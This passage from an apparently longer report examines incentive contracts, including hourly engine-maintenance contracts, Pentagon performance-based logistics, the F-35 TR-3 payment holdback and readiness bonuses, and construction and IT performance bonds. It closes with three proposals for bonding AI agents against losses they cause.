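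Even the direction of the estimated effect depends on some strong assumptions. When the draft allowed for similarities among engines with the same owner, the 90 percent confidence interval ran from 32 to 1,548 hours. When it used fleet size instead of the logarithm of fleet size, the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The equation for contract choice correctly predicted the contract for 81 percent of engines, but guessing "hourly" every time would have been correct for 79 percent.

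The correction also assumes that fleet size affects reliability only through the choice of contract. The median customer on hourly contracts had nine engines, and the median customer on time and materials had two. If larger operators take better care of their engines, the estimated effect of the contract would include the effect of that care. Records from before and after airlines switched contracts would have provided a better test, but the draft had none.

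The published article infers that the improvement came from more frequent scheduled maintenance and better care at each visit. Both make sense under an hourly contract, because the airline pays nothing extra for a workshop visit and so has less reason to delay it, and the maker pays for the next visit if it does a poor job on this one. The draft suggested that redesigned parts might matter most. Comparing engines of the same model would probably miss much of that benefit, because a better part can go into engines under either contract.

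### How to share the risk

An hourly rate can leave the maker with a very large bill if a part turns out to be faulty across a whole fleet, and a maker that worries about this will charge more. Kim, Cohen and Netessine (2007), in *Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains*, model how a buyer and a supplier should divide such risks. The buyer pays

T = w + αC − vB,

where w is a fixed fee, C is the supplier's cost and α is the share of it that the buyer reimburses. B is the number of machines out of action because no spare is available, and v is the penalty for each. The supplier decides how hard to work at cutting costs and how many spares to stock, and the buyer cannot observe either decision.

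Reimbursement protects the supplier but weakens its reason to economise. In the model, the supplier cuts its costs by (1 − α)/k, where k measures how burdensome the effort is. A supplier that would save $10 million if it bore all its own costs would save only $6 million if the buyer reimbursed 40 percent of them. The penalty makes the supplier stock more spares, but it also adds a cost of risk, which here is

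½ r v² Var(B),

where r is again aversion to risk, so doubling the penalty quadruples this cost if the variability of B stays the same.

In the model, a fixed fee and a penalty are enough if neither the buyer nor the supplier minds risk. If either side does, the best contract combines a fixed fee, cost reimbursement and a payment tied to performance. As costs become more predictable, a buyer that can bear risk more easily than its supplier should reimburse less of the cost and raise the performance payment. Defence programmes often follow a similar path. New systems start with cost reimbursement so that both sides can learn what support costs, according to *An Evaluation of Mature Performance-Based Logistics Programs*, a University of Maryland publication.

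This model treats the failure rate as fixed, so it cannot explain why engines would become more reliable. *Reliability or Inventory?* (2007), a companion paper by the same three researchers, lets the supplier choose the failure rate. There, a supplier paid for keeping machines available can make them fail less often or stock more spares to replace the ones that fail. If the buyer owns the spares, the supplier does not pay to hold them, so it stocks too many and invests too little in reliability. Payment for availability still gives the supplier a stronger reason to improve reliability than payment for parts does. But the supplier makes the best choice for both sides only if it owns all the spares.

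### Mixed results in defence

The US Department of Defense (DOD) adopted the same idea, calling it performance-based logistics. The contractor is paid for keeping weapons available rather than for parts and repairs. DOD made this its preferred way of supporting weapons in 2001. Four years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 15 programmes that DOD considered successful. Fourteen had not analysed costs and performance after signing their contracts, and the other found no savings, according to Government Executive's *GAO: Contracting vehicle fails to show savings* (2005).

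GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2008) examined 29 programmes, two of which were still candidates for such contracts. Contractors generally met or exceeded their performance targets, but it was unclear whether the contracts saved money. About half the programme offices had not done a business case analysis or could not document significant parts of it. Offices with fixed-price contracts usually knew only the total they paid.

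GAO could directly compare the two methods for only two systems, and the performance contract cost more for both. For the F100-PW-220, a Pratt & Whitney fighter engine, the Navy paid the manufacturer for support, while the Air Force maintained the engine at its own depot. The Navy's cost per flying hour was 16 percent higher in 2004 and 4 percent higher in 2007. The gap was much wider for the C-130J transport aircraft, but the more expensive contract covered more parts and locations. Neither comparison shows whether contractors made the equipment more reliable, and the engine comparison used a government depot as the alternative rather than a manufacturer paid for time and materials.

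Other programmes had better results. On the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter, Boeing invested about $11 million in improvements that officials expected to save $279 million over the aircraft's remaining life. The inflation-adjusted price of supporting the Navy's electronic test stations fell by 20 to 53 percent over eight years, which officials credited to the performance contract.

The Army's support contract for its Shadow drone shows that results depend on what the buyer measures. The contractor met its performance targets even though the drone crashed often and cost a lot to support. In 2006 the programme office changed the targets to reward reliability and fewer accidents. The accident rate fell, and the maximum value of the annual support contract dropped by 28 percent the following year.

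GAO also found that DOD's contracts were often too short. Most ran for one year or five, depending on the source of the money, and several programme officials said that contractors on annual contracts hesitated to invest in reliability. A longer contract doesn't guarantee investment. On a training aircraft programme that began in 1996, the contractor spent nothing on improving unreliable parts during a ten-year arrangement, then passed the cost of improving them to the government when the two sides renegotiated. Some buyers also paid for more than they needed. The Army wanted one missile system to be ready 90 percent of the time, but paid a bonus that kept rising until readiness reached 100 percent.

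A later evaluation was much more favourable. *Performance Based Logistics and Project Proof Point* (Boyce and Banghart, 2012) summarises a study of 21 programmes by Deloitte, Auburn University and others, working with a DOD office. Of the 13 programmes that had started under traditional support, 12 improved availability at lower cost. Prices fell in all ten programmes with base contracts of four or five years, but in only one of four with plain one-year contracts. Buyers may have given longer contracts to the systems they already understood best, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the contract from that of other changes. Boyce was a consultant to the DOD office and Banghart an adviser at Deloitte, and the detailed data are confidential. Incentives of this kind seem to have failed on the F-35 fighter. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the aircraft has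 become less ready to fly despite hundreds of millions of dollars in readiness incentives since 2020.

### Which of the engine's advantages AI shares

Aircraft engines suit this kind of contract unusually well. The airline can see when an engine needs repair, both sides can count the hours it flies, and the company that pays for failures also does the maintenance.

An AI vendor that runs its own model can easily count how often customers use it, but that count does not show that the model worked, as a flying hour does for an engine. A broken engine does not fly and earns nothing, whereas an AI vendor usually earns the same fee for a wrong answer as for a right one. The vendor can even earn more if the customer has to ask again, so payment by use can reward poor work, as a time-and-materials contract can. Suppose a vendor charges $1 per question, and customers ask 100,000 questions but have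 to repeat 10,000 of them because the first answer was useless. The vendor collects $110,000, and would lose $10,000 of that by fixing the fault.

Many AI failures are also hard to see, because a wrong decision can look just like a right one. An AI contract modeled on the engine contracts would therefore need the same sample checks as a reliability improvement warranty for AI, and the buyer would pay only for the share of decisions that proved correct.

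AI vendors most resemble engine makers in their control over maintenance, and a vendor that hosts its own model may even have an advantage. It can retrain the model or undo a bad update without waiting for anything to come into a workshop, and one repair can help every customer at once. The vendor loses this control when a customer downloads the model and runs it independently, and has only part of it when the customer writes the instructions or supplies the data.

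Performance contracts are also hard to price without a record of reliability. Rolls-Royce could use years of maintenance records to set an hourly rate. Companies told GAO in 2004 that for new systems they relied more on contracts such as time and materials, because without a reliable record they risked agreeing to pay too much for performance. *Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts* points out that earlier research had shown the advantages of performance contracts for established products whose reliability everyone knew. AI vendors often replace their models within months, so one model's record may be a poor guide to the next. If so, Kim and colleagues' approach of sharing costs first and raising performance pay later would never get past cost sharing, unless the buyer kept testing each new version on the same tasks and built up a record of the vendor's work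 across models.

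## Money withheld on F-35 jets until their software works

In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters because their latest computer upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), did not work properly. A year later it began accepting them again, for training only, and withheld part of each jet's price until the maker, Lockheed Martin, supplied the missing combat functions. A buyer could negotiate a similar holdback for AI software that arrives unfinished, although TR-3 itself is not a learning system.

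### Jets without their combat software

TR-3 is a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). It replaces the jet's main computer, memory and cockpit displays, and provides the computing power for Block 4, a later set of weapons and sensors. Lockheed was supposed to have TR-3 ready in April 2023. The main computer's design was immature, so its supplier delivered too few units, late and with quality problems. The software was also unstable. Test pilots found that it did not start reliably, and the radar and cockpit displays had problems too.

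Lockheed kept building jets during the halt and parked about 100 at its facilities. To make the software more stable, the programme switched off some combat functions that already worked on older F-35s, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. The Pentagon started accepting jets with this cut-down version in July 2024, partly because officials thought it too risky to leave more than 100 fighters parked with the contractor. An update that August allowed more elaborate training (Air Force Times, *New F-35s can fly combat training as DOD holds millions from Lockheed*, 2024), but the jets still could not be used in combat.

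### How the holdback worked

During the halt, the Pentagon withheld $7 million per jet, according to Defense One's *Lockheed won’t get paid in full yet for upgraded F-35s*. After deliveries resumed, the F-35 Joint Program Office, which buys the jets for the United States and its allies, withheld about $5 million per jet. In January 2025 the office told FlightGlobal that Lockheed had met the criteria to cut the withholding by about $1.2 million per jet, to about $3.8 million.

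An F-35A, the Air Force's version, costs about $82.5 million on average, so the holdback was always a small part of the price.

| Period | Withheld per jet | Share of an $82.5 million F-35A |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024, deliveries halted | $7 million | 8.5 percent |
| From July 2024, training only | about $5 million | 6.1 percent |
| From January 2025 | about $3.8 million | 4.6 percent |

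The full list of release criteria is not public. GAO gives two examples: showing that the jet's weapons work and completing the main computer. Lockheed told investors that the office would withhold part of the final payments "until TR-3 combat capability is qualified and delivered", according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Retaining Funding for Fighter Pending TR-3 Qualification*. But the office released the money in stages, and about a quarter of the original $5 million went to Lockheed before the US military had any combat-capable TR-3 jets.

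Releasing the withheld money in stages helps on a long project, because the vendor earns something for each step instead of waiting years for one large payment. But a completed component may be worth little to the buyer on its own. The new computer was mature by July 2025, yet DOT&E reported that the US services had received no combat-capable TR-3 jets by the end of that September. A buyer that wants working combat software should therefore tie most of the money to the last step.

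The two sides also need to agree on who decides when the work is finished. Lockheed announced a combat-capable version in June 2025 and later said it had completed the hardware and software configurations for its TR-3 contract, according to Defense One's *The jets were late. Lockheed got on-time bonuses anyway*. GAO did not expect the full upgrade until 2026. The Aviationist (2026) reported that DOT&E judged the latest TR-3 software unsuitable for its formal operational tests. If Lockheed's announcement had been enough to release the money, the withholding would have ended at least a year too early.

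The amount still withheld in late 2026 is unclear, because the programme office does not appear to have published a new figure since July 2025. It said then that it was still withholding most of the money, would release it in steps into 2026 and was also withholding money on newly built jets, according to The Star's *Lockheed clears F-35s jets over late software improvements*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* noted that TR-3 jets still could not fly in combat in June 2026, so Lockheed had presumably not yet earned the final release. GAO completed another report on F-35 production and modernisation that month, but the Pentagon blocked its publication, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*.

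### What a delay cost Lockheed

The holdback did protect the government. Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, described the principle to Defense One: "We will not pay for that which we have not received." If Lockheed had abandoned TR-3, the Pentagon would have kept several million dollars per jet without having to sue.

It is much harder to show that the holdback made Lockheed finish sooner. Since Lockheed gets the money when it completes the work, a delay costs it only the use of that money in the meantime. If H is the amount withheld, r the company's annual cost of borrowing and t the length of the delay in years, the cost is roughly

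H × r × t.

The Pentagon had accepted 174 training-only jets by May 2025. At $3.8 million per jet, the money withheld (H) was about $661 million. If Lockheed could borrow at 6 percent, another year's delay would have cost it about $40 million, or $228,000 per jet. Lockheed's sales were $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

So a one-year delay put about $40 million at risk, even though the Pentagon was holding $661 million. The full amount was at risk only if Lockheed might never finish.

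Finishing faster would probably have cost more than $40 million. GAO reports that the programme gave Lockheed more than $100 million for better software laboratories, and more than $100 million for repairs, hardware and test equipment for TR-3 and a related sensor. This money came from delivery bonuses Lockheed was going to miss. If the company had needed to spend $200 million of its own to finish a year earlier, the holdback alone would have covered only a fifth of that.

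Lockheed had other reasons to hurry. It had to store the parked jets, and a poor record could lose it future orders. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told reporters that Lockheed's sales already depended on finishing TR-3 and that the financial incentives were there "to strengthen that a little bit". The Pentagon requested 47 jets for fiscal 2026, down from 75. The cut of 28 jets was worth about $2.3 billion at the F-35A's price, but officials attributed it to the cost of keeping the fleet ready, not to TR-3.

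The threat of lost orders may now be weaker. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed a ten-year framework for at least 850 jets, which Congress must approve and fund (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*). In return, Lockheed will spend at least $7 billion of its own money on the programme.

The holdback also left Lockheed with a strong reason to keep delivering unfinished jets, since each one still brought in about 95 percent of its price. The holdback barely restricted deliveries, which reached a record 191 F-35s in 2025 while it was in force. Many of these jets came from the backlog, so the record does not show that Lockheed neglected the software to build more.

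The dates don't suggest a large effect on the software either. When deliveries resumed in July 2024, officials thought full capability was likely about a year away. By September 2025, GAO reported that the expected date had moved to 2026, and in June 2026 the jets still could not be used in combat. Lockheed did pass some tests and earn the January 2025 release, and the software might have taken longer without the holdback. There is no comparable programme without a holdback to compare it with.

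Some of the delay was also outside Lockheed's control. DOT&E found that the government had not provided enough modified aircraft for operational tests, partly because of funding and contracting delays. The tests needed eight fully capable aircraft, which meant planning and paying for about 12. If payment of the withheld money depends on tests like these, a vendor can finish its work and still have to wait because the buyer has delayed the tests.

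A holdback could make delay more expensive if the vendor permanently lost part of it each month. A monthly loss of 2 percent of the original $661 million would cost Lockheed about $159 million in a year, four times the interest. A vendor would want a higher price for taking that risk, and the contract would have to not count delays that the buyer caused.

Such a deduction would also compensate the buyer for lost time, which an ordinary holdback hardly does. If an F-35A serves for 30 years, each year uses up about $2.75 million of its purchase price. The government might save $200,000 to $300,000 a year in interest on the money it holds back for each jet. A training-only jet is still useful, but the interest would cover the government's loss only if that jet were nearly as valuable as a combat jet.

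### Bonuses for jets that arrived late

While the Pentagon was withholding money for TR-3, its production contracts also offered Lockheed bonuses for delivering jets on time. Under the contract for production lots 12 to 14, Lockheed could earn part of the bonus on a jet up to 60 days late, with the amount falling each day. GAO found that, despite late deliveries, Lockheed earned a large share of the on-time bonus available for lots 13 and 14, which it delivered between 2021 and 2024. The exact amounts are confidential.

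A bonus that shrinks day by day after the due date can make sense, because a late vendor still gains by delivering on day 20 instead of day 40. If the vendor lost the whole bonus on the due date, it would have no further reason to hurry after missing it. A contract can keep this incentive without paying for lateness by shrinking the bonus earlier, so that it reaches zero on the due date, and charging a penalty for each day after that.

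Lockheed delivered 110 jets in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days in 2023. Even with the 60-day allowance, a jet 238 days late would earn no on-time bonus. For the next production contract, covering lots 15 to 17, government contract managers expected Lockheed to miss most of the bonus because of TR-3. The programme then changed the contract and redirected the unearned bonus money to the laboratories, repairs and test equipment.

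That decision was defensible because the bonus could no longer encourage faster delivery once Lockheed had no chance of earning it, whereas a better laboratory might remove a cause of the delay. But Lockheed also learned from the decision that it might receive money after missing its target. Suppose a vendor would lose a $100 million bonus by delivering late, but sees an even chance that the buyer will redirect the money to it anyway. If the vendor valued redirected money as much as the bonus, its expected loss from being late would fall to $50 million.

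The contract with the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, penalised late delivery and paid bonuses for quality and for keeping assembly time down. Late deliveries cost the company more than $10 million across three production lots, but it still earned tens of millions in bonuses overall. All 123 engines it delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 155 days. Saving a few hours of assembly time did not help when suppliers sent parts months late. GAO concluded that neither company's incentives had improved on-time delivery, and recommended that the programme reconsider them. DOD agreed but announced no new action.

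Lockheed has also delivered every production lot with major departures from the contract's specifications, such as parts that crack early or wear out too soon. By March 2025 the programme had recorded 830 of these departures, and 475 remained open, some after 15 years. Officials said they planned to resolve them all but had no specific dates for doing so, and their database did not record the risk or cost of each one. TR-3, by contrast, had a sum of money and a list of conditions attached to it. A buyer that accepts a product with hundreds of known faults needs a similar list, or it may lose track of which ones the vendor still has to fix.

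### Readiness after delivery

Other contracts pay Lockheed to supply parts and manage maintenance once the military has the jets. GAO reported in June 2026 that the F-35's mission-capable rate, the share of time a jet can fly and perform at least one of its missions, fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal year 2025. The share of time it could perform all its missions fell from 38 to 25 percent.

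Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 decline in readiness to the unfinished TR-3 jets. At the end of September 2025, the US services had 812 F-35s, including 158 with TR-3. Even if none of those 158 had ever counted as ready, excluding them would raise the mission-capable rate only to about 55 percent and the full mission-capable rate to about 31 percent. The TR-3 jets therefore account for less than half of the decline since 2021. This calculation probably overstates their effect, because many arrived during the year.

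Most of the other problems were shortages of spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion. The programme office admitted that it and the services had spent too little on support while buying more aircraft, so Lockheed was not responsible for the whole decline. Paying for maintenance contracts cannot keep jets ready to fly if the buyer has not also paid for enough parts.

The bonuses were badly designed. From 2020 to 2023, Lockheed could earn about $269 million for better readiness and faster supply of parts. It received more than $114 million, although both measures generally stagnated or worsened. Lockheed could earn 40 or 50 percent of the readiness bonus for a jet fleet whose readiness was well below what the services required.

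The programme office and Lockheed also adjusted the readiness rate for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance the services had postponed. The adjustment moved Lockheed into a higher payment band in 19 of 39 periods. GAO estimates that the company would have received about $60 million without adjustments to the readiness and supply figures.

GAO found that the adjustments appeared valid under the contract. Some adjustment is fair, because a vendor should not lose money when its customer neglects the product. But each exception gives the vendor a reason to argue about the cause of a failure, and the buyer needs good records to answer. The programme office's records were poor. It gave GAO three versions of its payment spreadsheet, and it had calculated bonuses with a different formula from the one in the contract. That error saved the government an estimated $3.7 million.

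The office responded in 2024 by dropping the readiness bonus and rewarding only a measure of parts supply, which Lockheed could more easily control. The target was 77 percent, down from 82 percent the year before, and Lockheed had already reached 76 percent at the end of 2023. The bonus came to just over $3 million, or 0.2 percent of a contract worth about $1.6 billion, and officials called the amount insignificant.

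The current contract, for 2025 to 2028, rewards Lockheed for reducing the share of jets that cannot perform all their missions because they lack parts. Lockheed can earn money once this share falls to 38 percent, and the most demanding target is 24 percent. The programme's own goal is 15 percent. If the government does not buy the parts it has promised, the two sides may adjust the results again.

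Paying for parts makes it easier to hold Lockheed responsible, since a jet can be out of action for many reasons. But Lockheed also plans and manages much of the maintenance, and the new contract has no bonus for doing that well. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which paying for an easily measured task draws effort away from another. GAO suggested penalties for poor performance, stricter targets or no performance bonuses at all.

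Lockheed's largest recent effort to improve readiness also involved far more money than these bonuses. The company told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it had put up more than $2 billion in advance funding to speed up the supply of spare parts. It may recover that money when it sells the parts, and the prospect of future orders probably mattered more to it than a bonus worth a few million dollars.

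### After the vendor has finished

A holdback ends when the vendor meets its condition, so it rewards finishing the work but gives the vendor no reason to keep the system reliable afterwards. Once Lockheed has earned the last of the money withheld over TR-3, it would keep that money even if a later update made the software unstable again.

The TR-3 holdback covered only new jets, so it gave Lockheed no reason to fix the software on older F-35s. The military had used that software for years, and it was still receiving updates. According to DOT&E, the version that the programme intended as the last one for those jets was "predominantly unusable" for further operational tests during most of fiscal 2025, because it was unstable, it lacked some functions and new faults kept appearing.

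A narrow payment condition also may not cover new problems in the same product. Some new F-35s for the US military were due to arrive from autumn 2026 with weights in the nose instead of a radar, because a new radar was late and the old one did not fit. Better TR-3 software would not make those jets ready for combat.

The buyer of an AI system could hold back one payment until the work is finished and another until the system has proved reliable. Suppose a county withholds $100,000 because a benefits system cannot yet read a new wage form. It could release $50,000 when the system passes an independent test on that form, and the other $50,000 after a year in which checks on random samples find an error rate below 2 percent. A delay in passing the test would cost the vendor only interest, as with TR-3, but missing the error target would mean losing the second payment permanently.

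Even with the second payment, the vendor would have no money at stake after that year. If the vendor expects to keep updating the model, the county could hold back part of each year's fee, as Medicare's ACCESS programme does, and require the vendor to pass the test again after every major update. This is easier to arrange for hosted software than for a fighter jet, because the county pays for the software every year and so always has another payment to withhold from.

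## Performance bonds in construction, state computing projects and AI agents

A holdback protects a buyer only up to the amount withheld, and a warranty only up to what the vendor can pay. A performance bond addresses the second limit by making a surety liable if the vendor fails to perform. The US government has required bonds on its building projects since 1894. State computing departments have argued about whether to require them, and researchers have begun to propose them for AI agents.

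### How a bond works

The vendor buys the bond and includes the premium in its price. On US federal building projects, the bond usually covers the whole contract price, and the premium is mostly between 0.5 and 3 percent of that price (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018, *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*). On a $1 million contract, the buyer typically pays between $5,000 and $30,000 for up to $1 million of coverage.

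If the vendor defaults, the surety can pay the vendor's costs of finishing the job or hire another company to finish it. As a last resort, the surety pays the buyer. According to two American surety trade associations, NASBP and SFAA, the vendor agrees in advance to repay the surety, and the vendor's owners and their spouses sometimes have to make the same promise personally.

Like lenders, sureties try to accept only vendors that will fulfil the contract, and much of a bond's premium pays for checking the vendor's finances, management and record. Many European buyers instead ask for a letter of credit, under which a bank pays the buyer on demand. The bank has less reason to check the vendor because it has already taken the vendor's assets as security, so it loses little if the vendor fails.

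### When the vendor cannot pay

In an earlier example, a vendor could spend $30,000 on a repair that cut the probability of a failure from 30 to 10 percent. It had $250,000 at risk and an 80 percent chance of having to pay after a failure, so the repair reduced its expected payments by $40,000. But if the vendor owns only $50,000, it cannot lose more than that, whatever the contract says. The repair then reduces its expected payments by only $8,000, so the vendor does not make it.

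A $250,000 bond ensures that the county gets its money, but it does not directly change the vendor's decision. The surety cannot recover money the vendor does not have, so the vendor still loses at most $50,000 and the surety pays the other $200,000.

| | Without the repair | With the repair | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's expected loss | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Surety's expected loss | $48,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 |

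If the surety can verify that the vendor has made the repair, it can charge $32,000 less for the bond. The vendor then gains $40,000 by spending $30,000, as it would if it had the full $250,000 to lose. If the surety cannot verify the repair, it charges the same premium either way, and the bond protects the county's money without making the system safer.

In practice, a surety that expected to lose $48,000 on a $1 million contract would probably refuse the bond, because the expected loss is well above the normal premium. The vendor would then have to make the repair, raise more capital or give up the contract. The owners can also strengthen the incentive to repair by personally pledging money. If they pledge $150,000, they and the company together have $200,000 at risk, and the repair saves them $32,000, slightly more than it costs.

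### Evidence from federal construction

Bonded projects tend to be larger than unbonded ones, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the effect of bonds. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier selection and contract enforcement*, instead used a change in the law, with data on US government contracts from 2005 to 2015. Construction contracts above $100,000 needed a bond until 1 October 2010, when the government raised the threshold to $150,000. The threshold is still $150,000 under *28.102-1 General*, part of the federal purchasing rules.

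One study found that bonds reduced delays by 10.5 percent and extra costs by 3.7 percent. After subtracting the premiums, it estimated savings of about 4 percent of the budget for federal construction and 16 percent for mid-size projects.

The change allows a causal reading because it came from a five-yearly review of thresholds for inflation, and not from anything the contractors had done. A $120,000 roof repair needed a bond in September 2010 and did not need one in October. But the same change also freed contracts of that size from many of the government's own checks. The 2018 working paper separated the two effects by looking at other services, such as maintenance of equipment, which lost the checks but had never needed bonds:

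effect of losing the bond = ΔC − ΔS.

ΔC is the change in performance for building contracts worth $100,000 to $150,000, minus the change for larger building contracts. ΔS is the same difference for other services. Subtracting ΔS from ΔC removes the effect of the government's checks, provided that the checks mattered equally in both sectors and nothing else affected small building contracts at the same time.

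The working paper scored performance by dividing the planned time or cost by the planned amount plus any overrun, so a 100-day job that took 125 days scored 0.8. Losing the bond lowered the time score by 9 percent and the cost score by 4.2 percent. Losing the government's checks raised them by 7.2 and 5.3 percent, apparently because the paperwork had slowed contractors down.

The cost result was more robust than the time result. When Giuffrida and Rovigatti compared the affected contracts with smaller ones instead of larger ones, the effect on cost remained, but the effect on time was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Both effects were close to zero in models that did not compare contracts within the same government office.

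Some evidence suggests that sureties select better contractors. After the change, 15 percent of the firms that newly won building contracts in the affected range had previously won only smaller ones. Around a comparison date in 2008, when these contracts still required bonds, the figure was 5 percent. This is consistent with sureties having held back firms that were not ready for larger jobs. But the data did not identify the winning firm in about 57 percent of contracts, so these figures may not represent the whole market.

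The evidence on monitoring is weaker. Sureties have a right to information on progress and payments, and the buyer and contractor need the surety's consent before they change the contract. If sureties prevent small problems from turning into contract changes, such changes should have become more common without bonds, but they did not. When the parties extended a deadline, the average extension was about 74 days longer without a bond, but the average price increase was about $68,000 smaller. The 2022 article calls its evidence on both selection and monitoring "suggestive".

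Other researchers doubt that sureties can recognise a good builder. Kraft, Park and Gransberg argue in *Performance Bond* that two highway contractors with the same financial assets can get the same bonds, even if one does much better work. ENR's *Surety Guarantees* reports that the engineering firm WSP made a similar criticism in a report after a troubled project in Indiana. The surety producers' association replied that sureties already examine a company's past projects. Even if the critics are right, selecting wealthier companies may improve performance, because a company with more assets has more to lose.

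Fewer than 1 percent of federal construction contractors default. This could equally mean that bonds work or, as some critics conclude, that they are unnecessary. Similarly, a lack of claims under a weapon's warranty could not show that the warranty had failed.

Bonds also exclude some firms that could have done the work. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* (2026), a law review article, presents evidence that bonds keep out businesses owned by women and minorities, and suggests that the government reconsider them on smaller projects. It also argues that sureties duplicate the work of contracting officers, who must already check that a contractor is responsible. But Giuffrida and Rovigatti found that bonds helped on contracts of this size, so a government that drops them there may get more overruns along with wider competition.

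### The dispute over state computing projects

Some US states extended bond requirements from buildings to computer systems. *Leaving Performance Bonds at the Door for Improved IT Procurement* (2012), a paper by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, argued that states should stop requiring bonds as a general rule. It said that bonds raised prices, shut out small companies and added little to protections such as warranties, holdbacks and acceptance tests. States also rarely collected on the bonds, because a surety does not pay until the dispute is over, which can take years.

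In NASCIO's best example, North Dakota asked for a 20 percent bond on a new pension and insurance system for public employees. Nearly 90 percent of the sureties that the vendor approached refused to cover software. The rest wanted collateral for the full amount of the bond, and the vendor passed the cost on to the state. California had required a bond for half the contract value on every computing contract with progress payments. NASCIO blamed the rule for delays, higher costs and vendors dropping out, and the legislature voted unanimously to relax it in 2007.

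NASBP and SFAA replied that the purpose of a bond is to exclude weak companies. They put the usual premium for service contracts at 1 to 2 percent, whereas NASCIO had written that some bonds cost 40 times as much as before the corporate bankruptcies of the early 2000s. Both could be right, since the premium does not include the cost of collateral. On a $10 million contract, a 20 percent bond would require $2 million in collateral. The sureties estimated that a vendor could provide this with a letter of credit for about $30,000. But a small company that had to set aside $2 million in cash would lose $200,000 a year if it could otherwise earn 10 percent on that money.

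Full collateral also removes much of the reason to use a surety. A surety that holds $2 million in collateral against a $2 million bond has almost nothing to lose, so it has as little reason to check the vendor as a bank has when it issues a letter of credit. The state still gets its money if the vendor fails, but a holdback of the same size would protect it just as well.

The sureties' most persuasive example came from Oakland, California, where the police department spent $1.87 million on four technology systems that it barely used or never used because their makers had gone out of business. A warranty could not have helped, because no company was left to honour it. The city's auditor recommended bonds for all new technology contracts, but admitted that they were hard to get from small private companies that sell to public safety agencies. A strict bond requirement might have stopped Oakland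 from buying the systems, which would have saved it money in this case.

Neither side compared similar computing projects with and without bonds, and both had an interest in the outcome. NASCIO worked with a technology vendors' association and took several of its claims, including the 40-fold price rise, from an older vendors' group. The sureties sell the bonds they were defending.

NASCIO's account of how states pay suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to use bonds mainly when the state pays early and the vendor is small. A builder often needs money for materials before it finishes, but a state can wait to pay a software vendor until it has accepted each piece of work, so the state has less to lose if the vendor collapses.

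The bond also has to be large enough. The sureties asked whether North Dakota's 20 percent would have covered the cost of starting again. NASCIO itself noted that starting from scratch is often cheaper than repairing another company's half-written code. If a state had paid $6 million towards a $10 million system and then had to abandon it, a 20 percent bond would return $2 million, only a third of what the state had paid.

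### Three proposals for AI agents

An AI agent that moves money or changes a customer's files can cause losses much larger than its fee. Three papers propose ways to set money aside for such losses. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Agentic Risk Standard. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) covers damage such as wrongly deleted data. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) makes a bond part of a system in which the people an agent affects decide whether it may run.

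| Proposal | Who posts money | What triggers payment | Who judges | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Risk Standard (Hua and colleagues) | Customer (fee in escrow), agent's provider (collateral), underwriter (reimbursement) | The work fails the agreed criteria, or a covered loss occurs | An evaluator under the signed agreement | Simulation of 5,000 transactions |
| Bonded Recourse (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Agent's operator or a surety | A loss remains after an attempted recovery | Fixed rules if the evidence is complete, otherwise arbitrators | Artificial faults in a simulated database, local software trials and a test blockchain |
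| Resourced Authority (Chandra and colleagues) | Company that deploys the agent | A finding of harm that survives any challenge | A trusted verifier, with a right of appeal | Mathematical proofs only |

Under the Agentic Risk Standard, a customer who orders a report risks only the fee. A third party holds it in escrow and refunds it if the report fails the agreed test. A customer who wants currency exchanged has to hand over the money before anyone can check the result, so an underwriter can offer cover and require collateral from the agent's provider. In the simulation the premium is

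p × (M − D) × (1 + λ),

where p is the underwriter's estimate of the probability of failure, M is the sum handed over, D is the collateral and λ is the underwriter's mark-up. If the customer hands over $1,000, the collateral is $300, the probability is 15 percent and the mark-up is 20 percent, the premium is $126.

With no mark-up, customers chose cover for 45 percent of the simulated transactions and their losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter went broke. A 10 percent mark-up was enough to keep it solvent. With a 100 percent mark-up, customers chose cover for 13 percent of transactions and their losses fell by 24 percent.

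These reductions overstate the benefit to customers because they leave out the premiums. The simulation also fixes each provider's failure rate in advance, so it cannot show whether providers with collateral at stake would build safer agents. Failures fell by 12 to 23 percent only because some risky transactions did not go ahead.

The results also depended heavily on how well the underwriter judged risk. In an extreme case, the underwriter mistook every risky transaction for a safe one and charged so little that customers chose cover 82 percent of the time. It lost more than $67,000. Hua and colleagues consider estimating risk, not moving the money, to be the main obstacle. Risk is even harder to estimate for harms such as defamation or loss of privacy, because there is no agreed way to price them.

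Bonded Recourse is closer to a construction bond. Before an agent acts, the contract fixes what the agent may act on, how to undo a mistake, which losses are covered and how much the bond pays. If the agent deletes too many records, the operator's software first restores what it can from a backup. The customer then claims for any remaining loss, and a program on a blockchain pays from the bond unless someone challenges the claim in time.

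In the database test, the bonded system reduced uncompensated harm by an average of 49.8 percent compared with a system that only checked permissions and restored data. In one run, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payments from the bond covered 1,198 units of that difference. The other 1,332 units, slightly more than half, were harm prevented because the bonded system refused to carry out risky actions.

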